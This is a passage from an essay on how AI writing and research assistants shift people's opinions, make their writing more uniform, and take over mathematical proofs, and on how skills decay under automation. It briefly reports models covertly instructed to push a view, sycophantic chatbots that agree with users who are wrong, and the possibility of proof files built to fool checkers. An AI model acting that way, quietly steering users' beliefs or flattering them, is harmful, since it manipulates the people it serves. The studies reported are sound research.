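Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions from Jakesch and colleagues' experiment. Writers with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, partly because they spent time reading suggestions. Someone who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of writing about it, and 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in their own words. These odds probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it continued what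 people had typed, so a writer who began with loneliness would have seen more suggestions about it. Writers got a favourable or a critical assistant at random, so comparing the two groups avoids this problem. Each group wrote more about the topics its assistant favoured.

### Experiments on opinion

In the original experiment, Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others got suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. People who got suggestions were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue for the side GPT-3 had been instructed to take.

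In a survey at the end of the session, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. On the full scale, the favourable assistant moved opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. The effect on the posts was about 0.5, so the assistants changed what people wrote more than what they said they believed. Convenience explains part of the effect on the posts, because it was largest among people who wrote quickly, but it was still 0.34 among those who took four to six minutes.

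Few writers noticed that the assistant was one-sided. Its suggestions struck 10% of writers as unbalanced when it shared their opinion and 30% when it contradicted them. The experiment can't show how long the change in opinion lasted, and the assistant was much more one-sided than an ordinary one. It also sometimes suggested two or more sentences at a time, and *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites research in which longer suggestions had more influence on the opinions people expressed.

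Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues followed this up with two experiments on more than 2,500 people, published in March 2026. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, participants wrote about questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal and whether felons should be allowed to vote. On a five-point scale, people who had seen biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the position the suggestions favored than people who had not. About three quarters of those who got suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

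Science News reports that opinions also shifted among participants who accepted no suggestions. People inferring their opinions from text they accepted therefore can't fully explain the shift. Reading a suggestion and deciding what to do with it may be enough to have an effect, which fits what Bhat and colleagues heard in their interviews.

According to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants before they wrote, and others afterwards, that the AI was biased, but their opinions still shifted. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for conversation. Its 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot. A label saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made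 them trust it less, but did not reliably reduce its effect on how right they felt or on their willingness to repair the conflict. The warnings may not have reduced the AI's influence because people who know a suggestion is biased still don't know what they would have thought without it.

Mor Naaman, who worked on both autocomplete studies, writes down some thoughts of his own before turning to AI, so at least he doesn't see its suggestions first.

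### Drafting from a prompt

People who write their own text first may still prefer an AI's version. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to rate their agreement with political propositions, list their reasons and write a paragraph on each. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the list or the person's own paragraph, and the person could edit it until it reflected their opinion. People edited only 23% of these paragraphs, mostly lightly. They preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better.

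About 10,000 readers, who did not know AI was involved, rated both versions. On a 100-point scale, they judged the writers to be 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident in the AI version. The writers also came across as more optimistic and less angry. Most writers had said they did not want AI to make them seem more extreme. Warnings failed here too. Writers who saw a notice about this effect edited no more often than others and were just as likely to prefer the AI's version.

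The average change across 20 such ratings depended on what the AI had to work with:

| What the AI received | Average change in readers' ratings, in points |
|---|---|
| A number for how much the writer agreed | 10.5 |
| A list of the writer's reasons | 10.2 |
| The writer's paragraph, to improve | 6.0 |
| The writer's paragraph, to rewrite | 4.8 |

Some of this change was welcome, since the ratings included clarity and informativeness. But the change was almost the same when writers supplied their own reasons, although those reasons determine much of what a paragraph will claim. Even then, the AI apparently changed the tone and how strongly the writer seemed to hold the view.

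Röttger and colleagues generated several paragraphs and chose the one closest to the writer's own stance, which reduced the effect on extremity by 55%. Writers then preferred the AI's version in 49% of cases, down from 59%. They liked seeming confident and clear, and the selected paragraphs made them seem less so. Developers who want people to choose their product therefore have little reason to make this correction.

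Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found what seems to be the opposite change. They had 100 Americans write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 could use a chatbot however they liked. About half of those 55 had it write much of the text, and the share of neutral essays was 69% higher among these heavy users than among people without AI. Those who used it only for information or advice wrote essays much like those of people without AI. The two results may be compatible. Röttger and colleagues' participants told the AI which side they were on, and it made their case more forcefully. With an open question and no stated position, a chatbot may be more likely to set out both sides. However, the heavy users chose to rely on the chatbot, and people with no strong opinion may have been more likely to do so.

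### Editing the writer's own draft

Abdulhai and colleagues also tested the case where a person has finished a draft and wants only corrections. They used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Each essay came with feedback from a human expert and the student's second draft. The researchers had three AI models revise the first drafts using the same feedback.

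Models changed the meaning of the essays more than the students did when revising, and tended to move every essay in the same direction, even when told to correct only the grammar. The students' changes were small and went in various directions. One student argued that America was not ready for self-driving cars because the perks did not outweigh the cons. A model correcting the grammar reversed this claim, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready, so the argument no longer made sense. Models asked for minimal edits also removed 31% to 56% of the pronouns, which makes writing less personal.

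These were small, cheap models, so stronger ones may follow such instructions better. The measure of meaning also summarizes the whole text numerically, so a change of style could affect it. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites Sourati and colleagues' analysis of 880,000 texts, in which AI made the style more uniform and less complex while the core content stayed the same. AI editing probably changes the wording routinely and a claim only sometimes, and a writer who doesn't reread the result won't know whether a claim has changed.

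### Variety across writers

An individual may be happy with every one of these changes, but their combined effect is visible only when researchers compare many writers. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) compared short stories by writers who could get ideas from a language model with stories by writers who could not. Readers found the stories written with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers benefited most. But these stories were also more similar to one another. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer is better off using AI but readers as a group get a narrower range of stories.

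Similarity between stories is also evidence about how much influence the writers have. If two people would have written different stories alone but write similar ones with AI, it matters less which of them writes the story.

Around the same time, other researchers found the same pattern in essays and brainstorming. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a study in which Padmakumar and He compared people writing essays alone, with a plain language model, and with a model tuned on human feedback. Essays by different people became more alike with the tuned model. In an experiment on generating ideas, people using ChatGPT each had more ideas, but the group's ideas were more alike because ChatGPT offered similar ones to different people. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites a study that found a much larger difference, with each human essay adding two to eight times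 as much variety to a collection as each GPT-4 essay. That study compared human essays with AI-written ones, so it indicates what could happen if people handed over the writing entirely.

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) examined whose style writers converge on. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival or holiday, and to write an email asking for leave. About half got short suggestions from GPT-4o, which had no instruction to favour either culture. Its most common suggestions included pizza as the favourite food and Christmas as the favourite festival.

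Indians took 53% of their text from the AI, compared with 42% for Americans, and altered its suggestions in slightly more of the tasks. Both groups finished about a third faster, but the Indians' essays moved towards Western styles. Only 36 Indians had an assistant, so the size of the effect is uncertain. They worked for an online platform with mainly Western clients, so they may have been more familiar with American culture than most Indians, in which case the study would underestimate the effect.

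Newer studies mostly agree that AI makes writing more uniform. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, readers' ratings varied less for the AI versions on 22 of 29 characteristics, partly because AI changed the weakest writing most. Writers who had seemed least confident came across as 18.3 points more confident, while those who had already seemed confident gained only 2.6 points. Some of the convergence therefore comes from helping people who write badly, and that lost variety may not be worth regretting. Losing traces of a writer's native language is harder to call an improvement. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that these traces weakened when an AI model rewrote research abstracts, though the model rewrote every abstract in full, which few researchers would have it do. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*,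 describes a recent preprint that also found less variety across users.

However, several experiments did not find a loss of variety, which seems to be due to how people used the AI. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024), stories became more alike in genre when AI did most of the creative work, but not reliably so when people contributed to the ideas and the outline. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated Doshi and Hauser's experiment with plots from ten different AI personas, and variety did not fall.

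*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) followed networks of storytellers over many rounds. Stories from AI-only networks began as the most varied but became less so. Networks that mixed people and AI began at about the same level as human-only networks and ended as the most varied. Most experiments measure a single session with one assistant, which may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when people and AI keep responding to each other. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) also criticizes earlier studies for covering only a few fixed arrangements and mainly showing that variety *can* fall.

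### Feeling like the author

Bhat and colleagues' participants felt in full control because they could always delete or change what the AI had written. One said they had not been influenced, since they had turned down some of the suggestions. Participants chose which suggestions to keep but had no say in which ones appeared. Zhang, Wang and Yi (2025), in *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation*, use "agency" for initiating an action and directing it towards a goal, and "control" for the concrete means of carrying it out, such as commands and edits. Autocomplete leaves people with nearly all of the control in this sense but takes over some of the initiative.

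People who let AI write most of a text are more aware of what they have given up. In a study by Abdulhai and colleagues, heavy AI users found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote without AI found theirs. Yet they were about as satisfied with the result, and they submitted it as their essay.

People also submit AI text under their own names when their reputation is at stake. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, barred its reviewers from generating reviews with AI, and senior colleagues could see who had written each review. A detection program nevertheless classified 21% of the reviews for its 2026 meeting as AI-generated. Such programs make mistakes, but this one has a low rate of false alarms. When Abdulhai and colleagues compared human and AI reviews of the same papers, the AI reviews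 had scores about a point higher and put less weight on clarity and significance. A reviewer who submits such a review has formal authority over the judgment, but the AI may have determined which criteria mattered.

Readers, meanwhile, credit the person for AI's writing. Röttger and colleagues gave readers 20 pence each and let them pass some of it to a paragraph's author, who received triple the amount and could return a share. Readers passed on about 1.6 pence more when AI had written the paragraph, because they trusted the author more. Most of this extra trust went to authors whose image the AI had changed a lot.

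### What the writer keeps

The amount of typing a person does is a poor guide to which influences they keep:

| | Topic | Claims | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes the writer's sentences | The writer keeps the subject, but suggestions affect which aspects they take up | Move towards the suggestions, usually unnoticed | Shared; the writer still types much of it |
| AI drafts from a prompt | The writer keeps the subject and any points listed in the prompt; the AI chooses the rest | The writer keeps the side they name, but the AI affects how strongly the text argues for it | Mostly the AI's, because people edit little |
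| AI edits the writer's draft | The writer keeps it | The writer keeps most of them, though even a grammar check can change one | The AI replaces much of it |

Autocomplete can affect a text while the writer is still deciding what to say, even though it looks like the most modest kind of help. An editing tool may replace far more words and still leave the writer's argument alone. Writers who care mostly about their argument therefore have more reason to worry about autocomplete than about editing tools, while the reverse is true for those who care about their voice.

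### Editors, templates and genres

Writers have always worked under outside influence. Newspaper editors rewrite paragraphs and change headlines, templates determine what goes into a cover letter, and genre conventions require a detective story to include a crime. A human editor may change more of a text than an AI model does, yet few people would say the writer had lost control. On this view, AI suggestions are one more convention that writers learn to use or resist.

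Unlike a model that many writers share, human editors don't all push in the same direction. Suppose 10,000 writers each have their own editor, and each editor randomly makes their writer seem about 5 points more or less extreme. The average text then moves by only about 5/√10,000, or 0.05 points. If all the writers instead use one model that makes them seem 4.5 points more extreme, the average moves by the full 4.5. Real editors share some habits, so their influence wouldn't cancel out this neatly. But writers can't avoid the model's influence simply by choosing another company's product. The three models that Röttger and colleagues tested mostly changed readers' impressions in the same direction, and never in significantly opposite directions.

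AI suggestions differ from genres, although genres also affect millions of people in the same way. Genres mostly constrain the form of a text, so someone can write a newspaper column for or against the death penalty. They are also easy to recognise, whereas most of Williams-Ceci and colleagues' participants did not notice that their assistant was taking a side. Genres change slowly, but whoever runs a shared model can change its suggestions for all its users at once, for example with a hidden instruction like the one Jakesch and colleagues used.

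Editors also usually start from a draft, after the writer has chosen a topic and an argument. Writers can partly reproduce this order with AI by writing first, because language models tend to continue in the direction of the text they are given. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o suggested Indian content once the text before the cursor had an Indian context. Jakesch and colleagues found that GPT-3 followed people who argued strongly against the view it had been instructed to favor, and they had to add a second hidden instruction to keep it on that view.

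## Mathematics and science with AI that finds the answers

Unlike opinion writers, mathematicians can judge an AI's work by an outside standard, which is whether the argument proves its conclusion, and a computer can often check this. Mathematicians can therefore hand over an unusually large share of their work without having to trust the AI.

Mathematical research involves choosing a problem, finding an approach, carrying it out and checking the result. It also usually leaves someone understanding why the result is true. Until recently, nobody could prove a hard theorem without learning a lot about it.

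### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function begins as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to complex values of s. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from the negative even numbers, every s that makes the function zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes below x never differs from a standard estimate by much more than the square root of x.

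On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

Alpöge chose the problem, which he had cared about since childhood. As a student, he tried to learn every tool that might one day help solve it. Almost anyone asked to name a great open problem would have named this one, so his choice carried very few bits of information.

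His influence on the approach was greater. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for "function fields", where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, bounds the number of solutions of an equation by constructing a polynomial that is zero at each of them. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, so there are at most d solutions. If each solution is a zero repeated m times, as x = 1 is repeated three times in (x − 1)³, the limit falls to d/m. This repetition is called multiplicity. Mathematicians detect it by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

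*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how they got around this. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to a situation where the same tricks might work again. Claude then suggested a long chain of theta lifts, each imitating multiplicity. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million.

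From about this point, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The argument had moved into automorphic forms on higher-rank groups, a subject he says he has not mastered. He says some of his descriptions of those steps paraphrase a summary by Claude and might make no sense. He could still decide whether to go on and when to publish, but real authority over the content of the proof had largely passed to Claude.

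This is one participant's account, and he works for the company that makes Claude. It doesn't settle how much his guidance mattered. Anthropic describes an earlier attempt in which Claude failed to resolve the hypothesis and unintentionally produced a smaller result. That suggests a guide was useful, but the earlier attempt may have used a weaker model or less computing power. Alpöge also had a head start from others. His timeline begins on October 6 with a related argument from OpenAI and ends less than six weeks later with the generalized hypothesis. To measure his influence, someone would have to rerun the same model with no guide, or with a different number theorist. A different guide might have led it to another proof of the same theorem.

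### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check it, instead of publishing a paper. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) credits Lean with sparing mathematicians much repeated checking by hand. Each step in Lean must follow from the axioms or from something already proved, and a small program called the kernel checks that it does, regardless of who wrote the proof or whether anyone can follow it.

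The proof had about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. At 400 lines an hour, the rate assumed earlier for the Bun rewrite, reading it would take one person more than 20 years of full-time work. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, on four grounds:

- the formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis
- the code compiles without errors
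- the theorem it proves is exactly that statement
- Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accept the proof

Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false argument, assuming set theory is sound. The volunteers also ran the checks on an inert copy, in case the original files contained code designed to fool the software.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo and Andrew Sutherland of MIT each ran their own checks. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirms that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent checker checked the whole exported proof in under 28 minutes. Both used Claude Code to operate the checkers, but the verdict came from the checkers rather than from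 Claude, and anyone can run them again.

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein found that its theorems were identical to the original ones and that all six kernels in the test accepted it. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Alpöge as betting that most of his proof was unnecessary, and he was evidently right. Reading the short version at the same speed would take about five weeks.

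The one job left for people was to check that the twenty-odd lines stating the theorems mean what mathematicians mean by them. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains that no machine can confirm this. The line about the zeta function came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had already examined it, but three lines about L-functions came with the proof. Two of these cover only zeros whose real part is strictly greater than 0. Some L-functions have zeros with a real part of exactly 0, so "greater than or equal to" would have made the statements false.

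Nobody could have proved that false version, so the checkers would have exposed the error. A statement that was accidentally too weak would be more dangerous, because someone could prove it without proving the Riemann hypothesis. Machines took over the checking, but people still had to make sure the specification was right, which meant reading about twenty lines instead of 17 million.

### Ten thousand agents and a disputed idea

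OpenAI had already solved another famous problem with much less visible guidance. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars to anyone who can prove whether a smooth flow must stay smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speeds. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 OpenAI agents found a blow-up in 88 hours, with a computer-checked proof. If all of them ran the whole time, they did about a century of continuous work. Nobody could have followed them step by step as Alpöge followed Claude, so people had to give most of their direction before the run started.

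How much the agents did is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied the approach and the agents carried it out, but if OpenAI is right, the agents may have found the approach too. The proof doesn't show where the approach came from.

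The choice of problem also mattered more than readers would guess from the headline. OpenAI's agents proved that a flow can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the rules of the prize allow. Buckmaster and Alpöge answered the question without a force ten weeks later, with a great deal of help from AI, as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026).

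People sometimes find the right approach to a problem and give up on it. An internal Anthropic model recently proved that several basic computing problems have faster algorithms than most researchers thought possible. One is 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. An MIT computer scientist who helped write up the proof recognised the method as one she and her students had been trying since 2019, and which had failed on the examples they tested. She says that two prompts to an ordinary Claude model, with a student's old notes attached, would have been enough to finish the proof. By then she knew which notes to attach, which is a large part of the difficulty. Still, people had found the approach in this case, but lacked a person or an AI to keep trying it.

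### Knowing that a theorem is true without knowing why

Days after the Riemann proof came out, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true", in a remark that McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes. Rubinstein, with help from three AI systems, had written a 265-page guide by November 22. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen simpler claims, none of which it proves outright. According to Landymore, a full version in ordinary mathematical language runs to about 60,000 pages. (Alpöge had first put it at over 250,000, which he later called a joke.)

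*AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, argues that a proof must be intelligible to people and give them insight, and that AI has not supplied one. They are right that something is missing, but "empty" goes too far. In 1976 Gary Miller showed that a fast test for prime numbers is always correct if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, and mathematicians have proved many other results on the same condition. The results that need only what Alpöge proved are now established, without anyone having had to understand his proof.

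People need understanding to decide what to do next. Someone who knows why a theorem is true can guess which other problems the same method will solve, while someone with only a certificate has to ask the AI. They can still choose the next problem, but they rely on the AI for the reasons to choose it.

Machine checking lets people produce substantial results without knowing the subject well. Traytel (2026), in *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, had Claude translate a theorem from financial mathematics into Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean. Traytel, who claims to be "quite clueless" about the subject, chose the paper partly for that reason, to avoid the temptation to check on the agent every hour. After a short opening instruction, most of the prompts were encouragements to keep going. Three weeks later, Claude had finished a proof of over 100,000 lines. Human authors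 had already proved the theorem on paper, so Traytel did not need to judge whether it was worth proving.

*Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) gives an example where background knowledge mattered more. Von Hippel, a science writer and former physicist, challenged AI companies to do a calculation in a theory of particle physics. The calculation came from his old subfield, where he had tried something similar and knew how hard it was. Claude did it within about a month. An outsider could have typed the same request, but probably wouldn't have known it was a good test.

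AI can also help people understand. Claude shortened its own proof, and Rubinstein's guide would have taken far longer to write without AI, so it is risky to assume that explaining will remain a human speciality. But people still have to take the time to learn even a perfect explanation, and AI can't do that for them.

### The mathematicians' declaration

Many mathematicians fear that nobody will take the time. On September 11, 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration on AI companies. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) reprints it in full. The declaration describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because whoever did it had almost certainly found a new idea. Other mathematicians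 then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution until students could learn it from a textbook.

The signatories argue that companies break this connection when they use these problems as benchmarks, because they get the answer without the process. They say companies also often announce results too quickly to explain the new methods or credit earlier work. The declaration warns that mass-producing true-or-false answers "could destroy fertile ground", since mathematicians also give problems to students to develop their skills. It says AI could speed up real understanding, but that the outcome will depend largely on the people who control the technology. By September 16, more than 7,200 people had signed it.

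Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) includes one from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who thinks the objections will seem less convincing over time. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they don't fully understand. No individual can absorb the whole classification of finite simple groups, which fills thousands of pages by many authors. Nguyen sees a formally verified machine proof as one more tool of this kind, and thinks having to interpret it may push mathematicians to decide what is worth understanding. His employer competes to produce such proofs, but the precedent is real. It doesn't fully answer the objections, though, because many people each understood some part of the classification, and for now nobody can say the same of the 17 million lines.

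Others accept the declaration's goal and blame mathematicians for neglecting it. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU Munich, points out in the second response that universities have for decades rewarded people for producing papers, so it is strange to blame machines for doing it efficiently. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, agrees that the companies' goals are misaligned with understanding, but says that the mathematical community's goals are too, and that the community has not nurtured its students and ideas with the care the declaration describes.

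Some proposals would change what earns credit. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) wants universities to reward "motivated explanations" as they have rewarded proofs of open problems. Tao, in a lecture that McBurnett quotes, called for less emphasis on being first to solve a problem and more on digesting proofs, including finding a theorem's "right proof rather than its first proof".

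Solved problems may also keep some of their value for students. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He began with cubes and took the differences between them, then the differences between those, so that 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 gave 7, 19, 37 and 61, then 12, 18 and 24, then 6 and 6. He discovered that repeated differences of nth powers always end in a constant, n factorial. Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, but Gowers did not know that and still learned a lot. A student today could get the answer in seconds, so the exercise would depend more on the student wanting to work it out unaided.

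Professional research depends on careers as well as curiosity. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all answered before OpenAI released hundreds more results on October 6, and well before the Riemann proof. These are expectations, and people who were worried may have been more willing to respond. But if many early-career researchers do leave, fewer people will be available to turn machine proofs into something others can learn, while the number of such proofs is growing.

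### Doing research and judging what is worth doing

Mathematics has an unusually clear test of success. In most other research, someone also has to decide which experiment is worth running and what would count as a good result, and AI has so far improved unevenly at these tasks.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents finished, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users. OpenAI's researchers chose these tasks and presumably held back some that they expected to fail, so the figures measure how well agents carry out work that people have already defined.

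Agents can also find better methods than people when they have a clear target. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten faults in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. People had already identified the faults and decided how to measure them, so an agent could tell from a score whether its method worked. Finding an approach is therefore no longer a task that can safely be reserved for people, as Licklider proposed.

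Choosing between research proposals has no such score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could pick the better proposal in 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would do at least as well as that model about once in 25 attempts. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

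This is the best evidence that people still add something by judging what to work on, but it is limited. The labels record experts' opinions of the proposals, and nobody carried the proposals out to see which succeeded. People matched the labels only about three quarters of the time, so some labels are probably wrong, and a model with better judgement than the experts would lose points for disagreeing with them. A stronger test would fund both proposals in each pair and compare the outcomes years later. Until then, the results mainly show that models don't share experts' taste, which is a reason for experts to keep choosing if they want research to reflect their own priorities.

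### How tools can narrow what a field studies

Scientists may keep choosing all their own projects and still lose some of their collective influence over where their field goes. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, using a language model to identify those whose authors had used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects more than a year earlier.

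To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues converted each paper into a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Papers that used AI covered a range about 5% narrower than the others. There was also about 22% less engagement among the papers that cited them. AI use clustered in areas with plenty of data, where the tools work best.

The narrowing is small, and the study can't prove that AI caused it. More productive scientists may simply have adopted AI sooner, and popular topics may have attracted both those scientists and AI. Most of the papers in the study predate chatbots, so "AI" here usually means tools such as image classifiers. Agents that can read widely and write their own software might open up neglected topics, or they might increase the narrowing. Toner-Rodgers's 2024 paper on AI and the discovery of new materials is not evidence on either side,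 because MIT announced in 2025 that it had no confidence in the data, and the paper was withdrawn.

A field could narrow without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose 1,000 scientists are split equally between a topic with plenty of data and one with little, and each publishes one paper a year. An AI tool then triples output on the first topic and does nothing for the second. The first topic's share of papers rises from 50% to 75%, although nobody has changed subject. If half of the scientists on the second topic then switch because hiring committees count papers, the first topic's share rises to 90%.

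Every scientist in this example made a sensible choice, and none of them judged the second topic to be less important. Their choices were shaped by how much effort each kind of work took with the tool and by how the field rewards people. The same could happen in mathematics, since AI companies favour famous problems with checkable answers, and a question that nobody has yet stated precisely makes a poor benchmark.

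Hao and colleagues suggest building AI that helps scientists gather new kinds of data as well as process the data they have. In the example, a tool that made data on the second topic easy to gather would remove scientists' reason to leave it. A funder could pay for such a tool, but would first have to notice that the topic was shrinking while everyone's publication record improved or stayed the same.

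## Whether working with AI erodes the skill needed to direct it

Alpöge and Sumner could direct Claude well partly because they had spent years doing similar work without it. If AI does that work, experts may lose the skills they built by doing it, and their successors may never develop them. The collaboration would then stop being commensal, even if people still made all the decisions they made before.

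### Bainbridge's argument about automation

In the classic *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers of industrial plants and aircraft automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, but can automate only the parts they know how to specify. The operator keeps "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate", which in practice means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Taking over is the hardest kind of intervention, and automation has removed the routine work that used to prepare operators for it.

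Experienced operators move a process to a new setting smoothly and with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and correct, so the output swings back and forth. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching instead of operating may perform like a beginner. They will also usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong. Knowledge fades without use too, and operators learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. They also need to know the plant's current state. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, which someone answering an alarm can't do.

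Watching a computer work doesn't keep people ready to take over either. Even highly motivated people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. If designers installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator also has little basis for judging its decisions, which is why Bainbridge called monitoring it an impossible task.

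The better the automation works, the less practice operators get, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training. She was also concerned that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. According to *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, technology had become faster and more reliable three decades later, but the ironies remained.

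Only part of this applies to AI agents. Quick reactions matter much less, because a programmer can stop an agent and spend a day reading its code, while a pilot may have seconds to take over. But the programmer still needs knowledge to write good criteria and recognise a bad result, and Bainbridge thought people gain and keep such knowledge only by using it.

### A simple model of practice and decay

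A small model shows how skill might depend on the share of work that people do themselves. Let s be a person's skill, from 0 for none to 1 for as much as they could ever have, and let p be the share of their work that they do without AI. Each month, unaided work closes part of the gap between s and 1, at a rate g. Disuse removes part of the skill they have, at a rate d:

change in s = gp(1 − s) − d(1 − p)s

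Skill stops changing when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

s = gp / (gp + d(1 − p))

Suppose that g is 0.10 and d is 0.05, two rates invented for illustration. Someone who does half of their work unaided settles at 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.025), or 0.67. Someone who does a tenth of it unaided settles at 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.045), or 0.18.

In this example, a person who goes from doing all of their work unaided to doing half of it unaided loses a third of their skill, and going from half to a tenth loses them almost half of their original skill. The loss is slow. A person at a skill level of 0.67 who suddenly does only a tenth of their work unaided would still be at 0.59 after three months, and would take about a year to lose half of what they will eventually lose. A short study could easily miss most of the damage.

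The model's weakest assumption is that people learn nothing from work they do with AI. Several of the experiments below suggest that how much people learn depends on how they use the AI.

### Losing a skill, never acquiring it and no longer needing it

In the model, an expert and a newcomer who both do a tenth of their work unaided end up with the same skill of 0.18. In real life, the expert may notice the loss and can probably relearn the skill faster than a beginner could learn it, while the newcomer may never find out what they are missing.

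People can also stop needing a skill, as most programmers did with machine code. If people's skills without AI get weaker, they therefore become worse at directing it only if they still need those skills to choose goals, set criteria or judge results.

### Doctors who go back to working without AI

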